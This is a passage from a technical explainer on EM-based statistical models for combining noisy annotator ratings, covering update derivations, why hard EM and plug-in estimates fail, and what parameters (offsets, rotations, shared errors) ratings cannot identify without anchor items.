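log ∫ q_m(z) × [p(y_m, z) / q_m(z)] dz ≥ ∫ q_m(z) × log [p(y_m, z) / q_m(z)] dz.

The left side is item m's term in the log-likelihood. Summing the right sides over all items gives a lower bound B(q, Φ), where Φ stands for all the parameters. On the right, the logarithm applies directly to a product of Gaussians and turns it into a sum of squared errors, which is easy to maximize.

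The two sides are equal if the ratio in brackets is the same for every z, since averaging a constant changes nothing. That happens when q_m is proportional to p(y_m, z), which makes q_m the posterior. In the E-step (for "expectation"), we therefore set each q_m to the posterior under the current parameters, Φ_old. In the M-step (for "maximization"), we hold q fixed and choose the parameters Φ_new that maximize B. It follows that

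log L(Φ_new) ≥ B(q, Φ_new) ≥ B(q, Φ_old) = log L(Φ_old).

The first relation holds because B is a lower bound, the second because the M-step maximized B, and the third because the E-step made the two sides equal. So the likelihood never falls from one iteration to the next. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) credits this result to a 1977 paper by Arthur Dempster and colleagues.

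EM increases the likelihood from wherever it starts, so it can stop at a local maximum that isn't the best solution. *The Multiple Roots Phenomenon in Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Factor Analysis* (2017) notes that the likelihood of a factor-analysis model generally has several local maxima. The usual precaution, according to *Generative Models* (2026), is to run EM from several starting points. We can then keep the run with the highest likelihood.

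### The updates

Let μ_m be the posterior mean of item m's label and V_m its posterior covariance, the inverse of the precision matrix P. The E-step calculates two expectations for each item:

E[z_m] = μ_m

E[z_m z_mᵀ] = μ_m μ_mᵀ + V_m.

The second is a table of the expected product of every pair of qualities. The M-step needs it because squared errors contain squares and products of the label's entries, and the expected square of an uncertain quantity is larger than the square of its mean.

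Setting the derivatives of B to zero gives the M-step. Each annotator's weight matrix becomes

F_k = (Σ_m y_km μ_mᵀ) (Σ_m [μ_m μ_mᵀ + V_m])⁻¹,

where the sums run over the items that annotator k rated. This is a regression of the annotator's scores on the estimated labels, with a correction for the uncertainty of those labels. Without V_m the weights would be too large. With a single quality, if the posterior variance is a quarter of the label variance, leaving it out inflates the weight by a third.

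The coefficients that predict labels from features become

Θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀU,

where X has one row of features per item and U has one row of posterior means per item. This is ordinary least squares, with the posterior means in place of the unknown labels.

The label variance becomes

σ² = (1 / MD) Σ_m ( |μ_m − Θᵀx_m|² + tr V_m ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term is the squared distance between the estimated label and the prediction from the features, and the second allows for the possibility that the true label is somewhere else.

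The noise variance of annotator k, who rated M_k items, becomes

τ_k² = (1 / M_kD) Σ_m ( |y_km − F_k μ_m|² + tr(F_k V_m F_kᵀ) ).

Again there are two terms: the squared error of the annotator's scores measured against the estimated labels, and an allowance for the errors in those labels.

In the main text of their paper, Ramakrishna and colleagues use the previous iteration's Θ and F_k in the two variance updates, but in the appendix they use the new values. The likelihood cannot decrease either way, because the best Θ and F_k do not depend on the variances. The new values are preferable because only they complete the maximization.

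The update for F_k returns a matrix without an error message even when an annotator has rated too few items to determine the weights. EM also underestimates the noise variance, because a regression with many weights and few observations fits part of the noise. Even if we knew the true labels, the estimate would on average be only (M_k − D)/M_k of the true variance, which is 65% for someone who rated 20 headlines on seven qualities. Annotators with few ratings therefore look more precise than they are and get too much weight in the next E-step.

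### Why the posterior mean is not enough

Dropping V_m and calculating each annotator's mean squared error as if the posterior means were the true labels would underestimate the noise variances. Suppose three annotators rate one quality with weights of 1, no bias, and true noise variances of 1, 4 and 4. The features carry no information, so the prior is flat, and there are enough items that sampling error is negligible.

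Start from the correct variances. The annotators' precisions are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.5, so the posterior mean gives them weights of 67%, 17% and 17%, and the posterior variance is 1/1.5 = 0.67. A sound update should leave the correct variances alone. Plugging in the posterior mean does not:

| Iteration | Variances with the mean plugged in | Weight of annotator 1 | Variances with the posterior variance added |
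|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 4, 4 | 67% | 1, 4, 4 |
| 1 | 0.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 83% | 1, 4, 4 |
| 2 | 0.08, 4.08, 4.08 | 96% | 1, 4, 4 |
| 3 | 0.005, 4.77, 4.77 | 99.8% | 1, 4, 4 |

The weighted mean contains part of each annotator's own error, so ratings are closer on average to the mean than to the true label. With the correct weights, the average squared distance from the mean is smaller than the noise variance by exactly the posterior variance, 0.67, for all three annotators. That is a sixth of the variance for the noisy annotators but two thirds of it for annotator 1, the careful one. Annotator 1 therefore gets more weight, which pulls the mean closer to their ratings and lowers their estimated variance again, until the estimated label is just annotator 1's rating. Adding 0.67 to each estimated variance in the first step restores the correct values of 1, 4 and 4.

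Raykar and colleagues present this faulty iteration as a simplified version of their algorithm, for use on data without features. Their main algorithm compares each rating with the prediction of a regression fitted to all the items. When there are few features, a single annotator can't pull the regression's predictions towards all of their own ratings.

Adding more annotators helps only partly. With nine noisy annotators alongside the careful one, the careful annotator still ends up with all the weight. With twelve, the iteration settles, but it gives the careful annotator 42% of the weight instead of the correct 25%.

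Plugging in the mean fails because it treats every hidden label as one more parameter to fit. Barigozzi (2023) explains in *Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation of High-Dimensional Factor Models* that the likelihood can then grow without limit if one noise variance goes to zero. Setting every label equal to one annotator's ratings makes that annotator's errors vanish, and their density becomes infinite. The integral in log L prevents this by averaging over all the labels an item could have. Without the integral, collecting more items doesn't help, because each new item brings a new label to estimate. Barigozzi shows that the problem fades only as each item gets more measurements, which here means more annotators.

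Too many features can cause the same fault again, even with the correct updates. If there are at least as many features as items, the regression can reproduce any set of labels exactly. XᵀX then usually has no inverse, so a program needs a substitute such as the pseudo-inverse. The first term in the update for σ² also disappears, and the second is always smaller than the old σ², so the label variance shrinks towards zero. The labels are then free parameters again, and the likelihood has no maximum. The simulated data of Ramakrishna and colleagues had 500 features for 100 items. Penalizing large coefficients in Θ or using fewer features would avoid the problem.

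### Starting and stopping

Ramakrishna and colleagues initialize each item's posterior mean to the average of its ratings and its posterior covariance to the covariance of those ratings, then begin with an M-step. Starting from the averages ties each hidden quality to the scores of the same name. From a random start, the model's first quality could turn out to be accuracy instead of fluency, since the likelihood is the same either way.

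They stop when the log-likelihood changes by less than 0.001%. Any such rule can stop EM too early, because EM is slow and a small change doesn't mean that the maximum is near. *A Matrix-free Likelihood Method for Exploratory Factor Analysis of High-dimensional Gaussian Data* (2019) describes EM as well known for slow convergence in factor analysis.

The three annotators with variances of 1, 4 and 4 show how slow it can be. Suppose that we don't know the variances and start with 1 for everybody:

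| Iteration | Annotator 1 | Annotators 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 3.58 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 3.85 |

EM identifies the noisy annotators immediately, but its estimate of annotator 1's variance is still 23% too high after ten iterations. Close to the solution, each iteration removes only about 7% of the remaining error, so removing 90% of it takes about 30 iterations. *The Dynamic ECME Algorithm* (2010) traces slow convergence in a factor-analysis example to the same cause, with each iteration leaving almost all of the remaining error in several directions.

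For time series, Ramakrishna and colleagues stop when the log-likelihood changes by less than 0.5%. That rule would end this run after the third iteration. The percentage change also depends on the units of the ratings, because recording the same ratings from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 adds a constant to the log-likelihood. It is safer to check that the parameters have stopped changing.

In their experiments, Ramakrishna and colleagues estimate the labels of a separate validation set after every iteration, compare them with the true or expert labels, and keep the parameters that did best rather than the final ones. This protects against overfitting, including overfitting caused by too many features. But it requires a set of items with trusted labels, and people often use annotator models because they have none. They could instead hold back some of the ratings and check how well the model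 predicts them.

### Missing ratings

Missing ratings need no special treatment if the gaps are unrelated to the labels, because the sums in both steps include only the ratings that exist. Raykar and colleagues handle missing labels the same way. If an annotator scored only some of an item's qualities, we leave out the rows of F_k for the missing scores.

Missing ratings make the calculation longer. If every annotator rates every item, V_m is the same for all items, and each iteration needs only one matrix inversion. Otherwise, each iteration needs a separate inversion for each combination of annotators that occurs in the data.

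Ramakrishna and colleagues assume that a random subset of the annotators rates each item. The assumption fails if, for example, people skip the answers they find worst. The remaining ratings of those answers are then too high, and the EM updates don't correct for this. Assigning items at random and recording refusals make the assumption easier to defend.

### Ratings that change over time

Some annotators rate a recording continuously, for instance by moving a slider while they watch a film. Their ratings lag behind the film because people take time to react, and some react more slowly than others. *Modeling multiple time series annotations as noisy distortions of the ground truth* (Gupta, Audhkhasi and colleagues, 2016) uses a separate distortion pattern for each annotator and fits the model with an algorithm based on EM. It models one quality at a time, and Ramakrishna and colleagues extended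 the method to several at once.

In the extended model, the true label of a recording is a table with one row for each moment and one column for each quality. At each moment, the features predict the label with an error of variance σ². An annotator's score depends on the true qualities at that moment and at the W − 1 moments before it. With z_e(t) for quality e at time t, the score for quality d is

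y_kd(t) = Σ_e Σ_w b_k,de(w) × z_e(t − w) + noise, for w = 0, 1, …, W − 1.

The numbers b_k,de(0), b_k,de(1) and so on form a filter. If the filter from true pleasantness to the pleasantness score is (0, 0, 1), the annotator reports the right value two steps late. With (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), the annotator reports the average of the values two and three steps earlier, so a sudden change in the film appears gradual. Doubling every entry would double the score. A filter that connects two different qualities represents leakage, which can now also be delayed.

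Each annotator has W × D² filter entries in place of the simpler model's D² weights. For two qualities and filters 50 time steps long, that is 200 entries. Ramakrishna and colleagues tried filters of 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps and chose the length with the validation set. Random starting labels worked better here than the annotators' averages, so they ran each fit from 20 random starts and used the validation set to pick the best.

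They thought a full E-step would take too much computation. One of their collections has film clips of about 30 minutes, rated 25 times per second, so each clip has about 45,000 moments. With two qualities rated at each moment, a clip's label has about 90,000 entries and its posterior covariance has about 8.1 billion. They therefore used hard EM, which keeps only the most probable label for each clip. Ordinary EM, which uses the full posterior, is called soft EM.

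For given parameters, hard and soft EM produce the same labels, because a Gaussian peaks at its mean. But hard EM leaves out V_m, which is the shortcut that failed for the three annotators. Ramakrishna and colleagues justify using hard EM with a study of sentence parsing in which it did better than soft EM. Parsing is a rather different problem, though, and *Hard and Soft EM in Bayesian Network Learning from Incomplete Data* (2020) warns that the two versions may behave very differently.

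### The missing weights

For given parameters, the most probable label of a recording is the z that minimizes

Σ_k |y_km − F_k z|² / τ_k² + |z − ẑ_m|² / σ²,

where y_km and z now hold all the values for the recording in one column, the matrix F_k contains the filters, and ẑ_m is the prediction from the features. In Appendix C of their paper, Ramakrishna and colleagues instead minimize

Σ_k |y_km − F_k z|² + |z − ẑ_m|².

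The factors 1/τ_k² and 1/σ² have disappeared. The appendix justifies this on the grounds that the noise is independent, identically distributed and Gaussian. But the two expressions have the same minimum only if the label variance and all the annotators' noise variances are equal, and the model gives each annotator a separate τ_k² precisely so that the noise variances can differ.

The updates for the filters and for Θ do not use the variances either. The algorithm still estimates a noise variance for each annotator, but these estimates never affect the labels. The printed update for σ² contains an annotator's ratings where the label should be. This looks like a mistake, but it does not change the labels.

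Minimizing the unweighted errors over both the labels and the filters gives a slightly worse result than a plain average. In the example of the three annotators, with filters one step long, no features, and true labels with a variance of 4, this minimization is principal component analysis, which finds the single quantity that accounts for as much of the total variance as possible. It gives the most weight to the annotators whose ratings vary most, which here are the noisy ones.

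| | Weight of annotator 1 | Weight of each noisy annotator | Error variance of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision weights | 67% | 17% | 0.67 |
| Plain mean | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Hard EM without weights | 28% | 36% | 1.11 |

Annotator 1 alone has an error variance of 1, so adding the other two makes the label worse.

Leaving out σ² can also make the estimated labels less accurate, because the prediction from the features then gets the same weight as an annotator, however poor it is. Suppose three annotators have filters of 1 and noise variances of 1, and the features predict the label with an error variance of 10. The features then get a quarter of the weight, and the estimated label has an error variance of 0.81. Ignoring the features would give 0.33, and weighting them correctly would give 0.32.

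The unweighted expression also has no minimum when we fit everything together. Halving all the labels and Θ while doubling all the filters leaves the first sum unchanged and divides the last term by four. Each repetition lowers the total, so the scale of the estimated labels depends on when the algorithm stops. The steps also no longer maximize the likelihood, so the likelihood can fall from one iteration to the next, although the stopping rule still relies on it.

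Restoring the weights alone would not be safe, because hard EM with the correct weights is the plug-in iteration, which can give all the weight to one annotator or shrink σ² until the labels equal the prediction from the features. The earlier model that Ramakrishna fitted to recordings of children's speech can fail in the same way, because it weights annotators by their estimated noise and uses hard EM without the posterior variance. Having about 15 annotators per recording reduces this risk.

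A full E-step avoids both problems, and it doesn't have to calculate all 8.1 billion entries. A filter reaches back only W − 1 steps, so the M-step needs only the covariances between times less than W steps apart. The Kalman smoother, a standard method for time series, calculates such covariances in one forward and one backward pass through the data. Barigozzi describes an EM algorithm for economic data that takes its posterior means and covariances from this smoother. For annotation filters, the smoother would have to track the last W values of every quality, which is 100 numbers for two qualities and 50 steps.

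Even that is unnecessary for shorter recordings. In the film experiment, Ramakrishna and colleagues averaged the features over five-second windows. Averaging the ratings the same way would leave 360 moments per half-hour clip and a posterior covariance with about half a million entries, which an ordinary computer can calculate directly.

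## What can the ratings not reveal without outside information?

EM searches for the parameter values that make the ratings most probable, but different values can make the ratings equally probable. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Several parameters of the annotator model are not identifiable, so collecting more ratings does not help estimate them.

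### Why one quality needs three annotators

Take Jöreskog's model for a single quality, without item features:

y_km = b_k + f_k z_m + η_km.

σ² is then the variance of the hidden labels themselves. If the annotators' errors are independent, the ratings have these covariances and variances:

C_jk = f_j f_k σ² for two different annotators

C_kk = f_k²σ² + τ_k².

The term f_k²σ² is the part of annotator k's variance that comes from the hidden label.

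Ratings from two annotators provide only two variances and one covariance, for example C11 = 2.0, C22 = 1.5 and C12 = 1.2. Annotator 1 could be free of noise, in which case annotator 2's noise variance would be 0.78. Or annotator 2 could be free of noise, and annotator 1's noise variance would be 1.04. Both explanations, and every one in between, fit these values equally well.

A third annotator settles the matter. Multiplying annotator 1's two covariances and dividing by the remaining one gives

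C12 × C13 / C23 = (f_1f_2σ²)(f_1f_3σ²) / (f_2f_3σ²) = f_1²σ²,

and therefore

τ_1² = C11 − C12 × C13 / C23.

With C13 = 0.8 and C23 = 0.6, the hidden label accounts for 1.2 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.6 of annotator 1's variance of 2.0, and the other 0.4 is noise. If C33 = 1.0, the same calculation gives annotators 2 and 3 a noise variance of 0.6 each.

Earth scientists call this calculation triple collocation and use it to compare satellites, buoys and weather models. In *Extended triple collocation*, McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues (2014) count six variances and covariances but seven unknowns: three weights f_k, three noise variances and the variance of the truth, σ². The weights and σ appear only as the three products f_kσ, which leaves six unknowns, so the noise variances can be solved for but the weights cannot be separated from σ. The signs of the weights are also ambiguous, because the covariances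 would be the same if every annotator used the scale backwards.

Informative item features can replace the third annotator. If annotator 2's scores rise only three quarters as fast as annotator 1's when the features change, then f_2/f_1 = 0.75, and C12 gives the rest. But this assumes that the annotators' errors are unrelated to the features, which is false if answer length is a feature and annotators overrate long answers.

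### Older versions and negative variances

F. E. Grubbs published a simpler version in 1948. *Estimation of Precision of Measurement and Product Variability* (O'Bryon, 1977) describes a US Army computer program based on it. In destructive testing nobody can measure the same event twice, so several instruments record it at once. Grubbs assumed that all instruments have a weight of 1. Two instruments are then enough, because C11 − C12 is the noise variance of instrument 1. With three instruments, the estimate is C11 + C23 − C12 − C13, which does not depend on how much the measured events vary.

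The calculation for the opening table, where every pair of annotators had a covariance of 3.25, also assumed equal weights. If the weights differ, the formula is wrong. Here it gives noise variances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 instead of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, so annotator 2 looks the most precise.

Factor analysis uses the version with unequal weights, since a model with one hidden factor and three tests has exactly the equations above. Nutrition researchers call it the method of triads. According to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, they often apply it to a food questionnaire, a recall of the past 24 hours and a biological marker to estimate how closely each correlates with what people really ate. For annotator 1, the correlation between the ratings and the true labels would be the square root of 1.6/2.0, or 0.89.

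The formula can also return a negative variance, although a true variance cannot be negative. *Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women* reports a correlation of 1.10 between estimated and true intake of vitamin B12, which the researchers reset to 1. Taken literally, a correlation of 1.10 would mean that true intake accounts for 121% of the questionnaire's variance and error for −21%. Factor analysts call a noise variance of zero or below a Heywood case, after a 1931 paper. *Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown* (2018) cites a 1967 study in which Jöreskog found such solutions quite frequently in 11 data sets.

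One cause of a negative estimate is chance. With 50 items and Gaussian ratings, the estimate of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.3, so a negative result would not be unusual. With 500 items, which McColl and colleagues cite as a recommendation, the standard error is about 0.09. Estimates are also unstable when C23 is close to zero, because the formula divides by it.

The other cause is a false assumption, such as the assumption that errors are independent. More data distinguishes the two causes. *Heywood cases in unidimensional factor models and item response models* (2021) points out that a large sample makes a Heywood case less likely if the true correlations do not imply one, and more likely if they do.

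EM avoids negative variances, but it can still push a variance towards zero. Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem and capped each annotator's precision. *Maximum softly penalised likelihood in factor analysis* (Sterzinger, Kosmidis and Moustaki, 2025) studies penalties that grow without limit as a noise variance approaches zero. It proves that two such penalties always keep the estimates above zero, and it scales them down as data accumulate because a penalty that is too strong biases the other estimates. These penalties help when a variance estimate falls near zero by chance. If it does so because the annotators' errors are not independent, a penalty hides this sign of dependence without correcting for it.

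### When annotators share errors

Suppose the noise variances are still 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, but annotators 1 and 2 now tend to make the same mistakes, so that their errors have a covariance of 0.3. Perhaps both overrate confident answers. C12 rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and nothing else changes. The formula now gives annotator 1 a noise variance of 2.0 − 1.5 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 0. Annotator 3, who has done nothing different, looks noisier than before. The table also shows what happens if annotators 2 and 3 share the errors instead, which raises C23 from 0.6 to 0.9:

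| | True noise variance | Estimate if 1 and 2 share errors | Estimate if 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

In both cases the model wrongly attributes agreement to accuracy. When annotators 1 and 2 share errors, the estimated labels lose little accuracy because all the weight goes to annotator 1, who is the most accurate of the three. But the model incorrectly treats these labels as certain.

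When annotators 2 and 3 share errors, the model gives most of the weight to annotator 2, and the squared correlation between the estimated and true labels is 0.68. The plain mean would give 0.79, and annotator 1 alone would give 0.80. The model does worse than averaging because it treats the most accurate annotator as an outlier.

Three annotators give six equations for six unknowns, so no equation is left to test the assumptions. A fourth annotator adds four equations but only two unknowns, so shared errors can make the equations contradict each other. In the earlier case where annotators 1 and 2 share errors, adding a fourth annotator with independent errors lets us estimate annotator 1's noise variance from three different pairs of the other annotators. Using annotators 3 and 4 gives the correct value of 0.4, while using annotator 2 with either 3 or 4 gives zero.

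Something is wrong, but the ratings do not show what. They are equally consistent with annotators 3 and 4 sharing errors and annotator 1 having no noise, in which case the two estimates of zero are right. Deciding between these explanations requires more annotators or some knowledge of which annotators are likely to share errors.

McColl and colleagues ran a similar check on wind measurements. They combined the same kinds of buoy data and weather forecasts with each of three satellite products, using between 32,000 and 77,000 triples per product. The estimated errors of the buoys and forecasts should have been the same each time, but they differed slightly, by more than chance could explain. McColl and colleagues suspect that the assumptions did not quite hold.

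If we can tell which annotators belong to the same group, we can model their shared errors. Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods for categorical labels that first sort annotators into groups by the correlations between their answers. Each group then has its own hidden label for each item, which is a distorted version of the true label. Related methods exist for LLM judges.

Ratings alone cannot identify an error that all annotators share. Suppose everyone responds to z_m + u_m, where z_m is the true label and u_m is a bonus for long answers that is independent of z_m. The covariance between any two annotators j and k is then f_jf_k(σ² + the variance of u), just as it would be if z_m + u_m were the true label. The model therefore fits perfectly, however many annotators there are. If annotators differ in how much they favour length, the ratings may show that there are two hidden quantities,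 but not which one is quality.

### Offsets that everyone has in common

The covariances don't depend on the offsets, so any information about leniency must come from the average ratings. Each annotator's average is b_k + f_k times the mean label. K annotators therefore give K equations, but there are K + 1 unknowns even if we know the weights: the K offsets and the mean label. If we lower every label by c points and raise each annotator's offset by f_k × c, the expected ratings stay the same. Features do not help, because the regression that predicts labels from them can lower its constant by c.

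If all annotators in a panel are two points too generous, the estimated labels are two points too high. This affects how many answers reach a pass mark of 7, but not which of two chatbots gets the better score.

Fixing the overall level of the true values requires an assumption from outside the ratings. O'Bryon's program compares an instrument under test with two standard ones and takes the midpoint of the two standards' readings as the best estimate of the truth. If both standards read too high, a correct instrument appears to read too low. Li and colleagues assume that viewers' offsets average zero, which makes the average viewer the standard.

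Zhu and colleagues used outside evidence instead. Their annotators were programs that measured a heartbeat interval, and earlier studies suggested that such programs give longer measurements than people do. They therefore gave the offsets a prior distribution with a mean of 10 milliseconds. The ratings could not have revealed an error in that mean, because changing it shifts all the estimated labels by the same amount and leaves the fit unchanged.

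### Rotating the hidden qualities

With several qualities, more can go wrong. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so that RᵀR = RRᵀ = I. Let c be any positive number. Replace the hidden labels with

z*_m = cRz_m

and adjust the parameters to match:

Θ* = cΘRᵀ, σ* = cσ, F*_k = F_kRᵀ/c.

The noise variances τ_k² stay as they are. To see that the likelihood does not change, start with the first equation of the model, z_m = Θᵀx_m + ε_m. Multiplying it by cR gives

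z*_m = cRΘᵀx_m + cRε_m = Θ*ᵀx_m + ε*_m.

The new error ε*_m has covariance c²σ²RRᵀ = σ*²I, so the new labels satisfy the first equation with the new parameters. For the second equation,

F*_k z*_m = (F_kRᵀ/c)(cRz_m) = F_k z_m.

Every annotator's expected score is unchanged. The two sets of parameters therefore assign the same probability to any ratings, and no amount of data can distinguish between them.

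Although the features predict the labels, they do not remove this freedom. We estimate Θ from the ratings, so Θ rotates with the labels. The features would help only if we knew Θ from another source, such as a regression trained on trusted labels.

R must be orthogonal because any other invertible matrix would break the model's assumption that the prediction errors for different qualities are independent and equally large. *Extending mixtures of factor models using the restricted multivariate skew-normal distribution* (2013) gives D(D − 1)/2 as the number of constraints needed to remove the rotation, which is one for two qualities and 21 for the seven qualities of the news headlines. Fixing the scale c requires one more.

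Suppose every annotator in a panel has the same leakage, with half of an answer's fluency added to its accuracy score. The table shows three sets of weights that have exactly the same likelihood:

| | Fluency score | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1 × fluency | 0.5 × fluency + 1 × accuracy |
| Rotated by 27° | 0.89 × fluency + 0.45 × accuracy | 1.12 × accuracy |
| Rotated by 14° | 0.97 × fluency + 0.24 × accuracy | 0.24 × fluency + 1.09 × accuracy |

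After a rotation of 27°, the leakage runs from accuracy to fluency instead, and after a rotation of 14° it runs equally in both directions. The variance of each score and the covariance between the two scores are the same in all three cases, so we cannot tell from the ratings which way the halo effect runs.

The rotation also changes the estimated labels. Even without noise, the fluency estimates in the second row would have a correlation of only 0.89 with true fluency if the two true qualities were independent and had equal variance. Ramakrishna and colleagues report Pearson's correlation alongside a stricter measure that penalizes errors of scale. Rescaling the estimates does not change Pearson's correlation, but a rotation that mixes one quality with another can.

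The change does not affect comparisons between annotators, because R and c cancel in the product F_jF_k⁻¹. Suppose annotator A has no leakage and annotator B has the leakage in the table's first row. The ratings can show that B's expected accuracy score equals A's plus half of A's fluency score. They cannot show that B is at fault, because A might be penalizing fluent answers while B scores them correctly.

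Rotation does no harm when predicting ratings or estimating their covariances, as *Bayesian group latent factor analysis with structured sparsity* (2014) notes, but it matters when anyone interprets the individual factors. Users of an annotator model always need to interpret them, because they want a label for accuracy rather than for a mixture of factors.

The rotational ambiguity arises partly because a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions is unchanged by rotation. Dawid and Skene's categorical model does not have this ambiguity. Ibrahim and colleagues report that three annotators suffice to identify this model, up to the order of the categories, if they label enough items in common and each annotator's table of error probabilities is invertible.

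### Qualities that change places

The linear-Gaussian model has the same problem with order, called label switching. R can exchange two qualities, so EM can return them in the wrong order from a random start. R can also reverse a quality, so that high numbers mean bad answers and every annotator has a negative weight on it. Seven qualities have 645,120 combinations of order and sign, which all fit the ratings equally well.

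Removing the other rotations still leaves the order and signs of the factors undetermined. *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) rotates the weights so that each measurement depends mainly on one factor, but then needs a second step to settle the signs and order. According to *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025), factor analysts accept changes of order and sign because these do not affect how they interpret the factors. Such changes matter more in annotator models, where the qualities are named before the analysis begins.

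Ramakrishna and colleagues found label switching in their experiments and reassigned the estimated labels by hand where necessary. It is reasonable to do this using the weights, for instance by looking for the hidden quality that contributes most to the accuracy scores. Using the true labels would inflate the model's reported accuracy, because true labels aren't available for new data.

### Annotators who give only one general impression

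Ratings also reveal little about the difference between two qualities when annotators barely distinguish between them. If every entry of a weight matrix is 1, the fluency and accuracy scores both equal fluency plus accuracy, apart from noise. An answer with a fluency of 3 and an accuracy of 7 gets the same expected scores as one with the values reversed. If all annotators are like this, the ratings give information about the sum of the two qualities but no information about their difference.

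Ramakrishna and colleagues encountered this case in simulations with 100 artificial annotators, each of whom rated 10 items. All annotators in a data set had the same weight matrix, with ones on the diagonal and the same leakage in both directions. The researchers raised the leakage from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For most values, the average estimated matrix was close to the true one. At a leakage of 1, all the estimates were near 0.5 instead of 1, which Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute to the lack of identifiability.

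Halving all the weights and doubling all the labels doesn't change the likelihood, so 0.5 fits as well as 1. EM probably arrived at 0.5 because of its starting values. It began with the annotators' average scores, and here both averages are close to s, the sum of the two qualities. Each score is s = 0.5 × s + 0.5 × s, so weights of 0.5 fit immediately and EM stays there.

The difficulty begins before the leakage reaches 1. With a leakage of 0.9, raising both fluency and accuracy by one point raises each score by 1.9 points, but raising fluency by one point and lowering accuracy by one point changes each score by only 0.1. The second effect is 19 times smaller, so estimating the difference between the two qualities as precisely as their sum takes about 361 times as many ratings.

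### Assumptions that settle the answer

Each remedy for rotation adds an assumption, and the ratings cannot fully test it.

The simplest way to rule out rotations is to require diagonal weight matrices, which assumes that there is no leakage between qualities. A rotation would introduce leakage, so only the signs and the common scale remain undetermined, and we can fix these by requiring positive weights and setting σ to 1. But if every annotator adds half of an answer's fluency to its accuracy score, the estimated accuracy labels will also include that half.

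Factor analysts often forbid only some of the leakage, by setting the weights above the diagonal to zero and requiring the weights on the diagonal to be positive. Constraining one annotator's weights this way is enough. In the two-quality example, if fluency is listed first, fluency may affect that annotator's accuracy score, but accuracy may not affect the fluency score. If everyone has the leakage in the table's first row, this constraint recovers the true weights, apart from scale. Listing accuracy first would instead select the second row, where the leakage is reversed. Choosing the order therefore means making a psychological assumption about which quality can affect the annotator's score for the other.

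A prior centred on the identity matrix is less rigid. It penalises weight matrices that differ from I, which assumes that most annotators use the scales roughly as intended. Among solutions with equal likelihood, it selects the one closest to I. For the panel in the table, that is the third row, with all the weights about 8% smaller. The prior thus takes leakage that runs in one direction and splits it equally between the two directions. Ramakrishna and colleagues left the choice of a prior on F_k to future work.

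More data would not correct the split. *A Parameterization-Invariant DIC* (2026) explains that, when the prior allows all parameter values, a Bayesian model with hidden variables is identifiable exactly when its likelihood is. If several solutions fit the data equally well, any preference among them comes from the prior.

Another approach is to use one annotator as the reference and set that annotator's weight matrix to I. The reference annotator may be noisy but must have no leakage and use the scales as intended. McColl and colleagues treat the buoys this way. With annotator 1 of the first example as the reference, the covariances give the other weights, f_2 = C23/C13 = 0.75 and f_3 = C23/C12 = 0.5. The choice of reference affects only the weights and offsets, not the noise variances.

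With several qualities, a trusted annotator fixes more than rotation and scale. We can then estimate the covariance of the qualities instead of assuming that they are uncorrelated given the features, so real correlation between fluency and accuracy no longer looks like leakage in every annotator's matrix. However, any leakage in the trusted annotator's ratings becomes part of the definition of the labels, and the other annotators' matrices describe only how they differ from that person.

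If we can't trust any single annotator that much, we can require the weight matrices to average to I. This constraint also allows the qualities to be correlated. The label is then the score that the average annotator would give without noise. Suppose half of the annotators have no leakage and the other half let half of the fluency into their accuracy scores. The estimated accuracy labels will contain a quarter of the fluency. The annotators who leak will appear to have a leakage of 0.25, and the others a leakage of −0.25, as if they marked fluent answers down.

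For categorical labels the assumptions can be weaker, because only the order of the categories is in doubt. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the assumption that each annotator's table of error probabilities has its largest entries on the diagonal, meaning that the correct label is the annotator's most likely answer for every category. If each category has an annotator who recognizes it almost perfectly, even the joint answers of pairs of annotators are enough to determine the error probabilities.

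### Anchor items

Anchor items are items whose true labels we know independently of the annotators. We can use these labels in place of assumptions about the annotators. If z_m is known, the second equation of the model is an ordinary regression, so we can estimate each annotator's weights and offsets directly from their ratings of the anchors.

Only a few anchors are needed to fix the rotation, the scale and the common offset, because these are the same for the whole panel. Without noise, D + 1 anchors are enough if their labels differ in all D directions. For fluency and accuracy, the three anchors could be an answer that is poor in both respects, one that is only fluent and one that is only accurate. In one of their experiments on brightness and saturation, Ramakrishna and colleagues hid a reference image with fixed values after every ten images to prevent bias. If the model treated those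 values as known, one such image could be enough to fix an offset, but not to determine how strongly an annotator responds to differences.

When ratings are noisy, we need more anchors. Suppose five annotators share a common offset, have no other bias, and each rate 20 anchors with a noise variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the estimate of the offset has a standard error of 0.1. If the errors of every pair of annotators have a covariance of 0.3, the standard error is 0.15. Adding annotators cannot bring it below 0.12, but adding anchors can.

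Anchors are also the only remedy here that exposes shared errors directly. Once we know the true labels, we can subtract each annotator's expected scores from their actual scores and check whether the remaining errors are correlated. In the example where annotators 1 and 2 had an error covariance of 0.3, we could estimate it from 50 anchors with a standard error of about 0.08, if we already knew the annotators' weights. The same method can detect an error that all annotators share, which no number of ordinary ratings could reveal.

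This works only if the annotators treat anchors like other items. Anchors with obvious answers would make everyone look precise, and annotators who recognize an anchor may take more care over it. The labels must also be right. An instrument or the experimenter can supply them for a heartbeat or the brightness of an image, but the known label for the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer usually comes from other people, who may share the annotators' errors.

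## Does the model recover labels better than averaging does?

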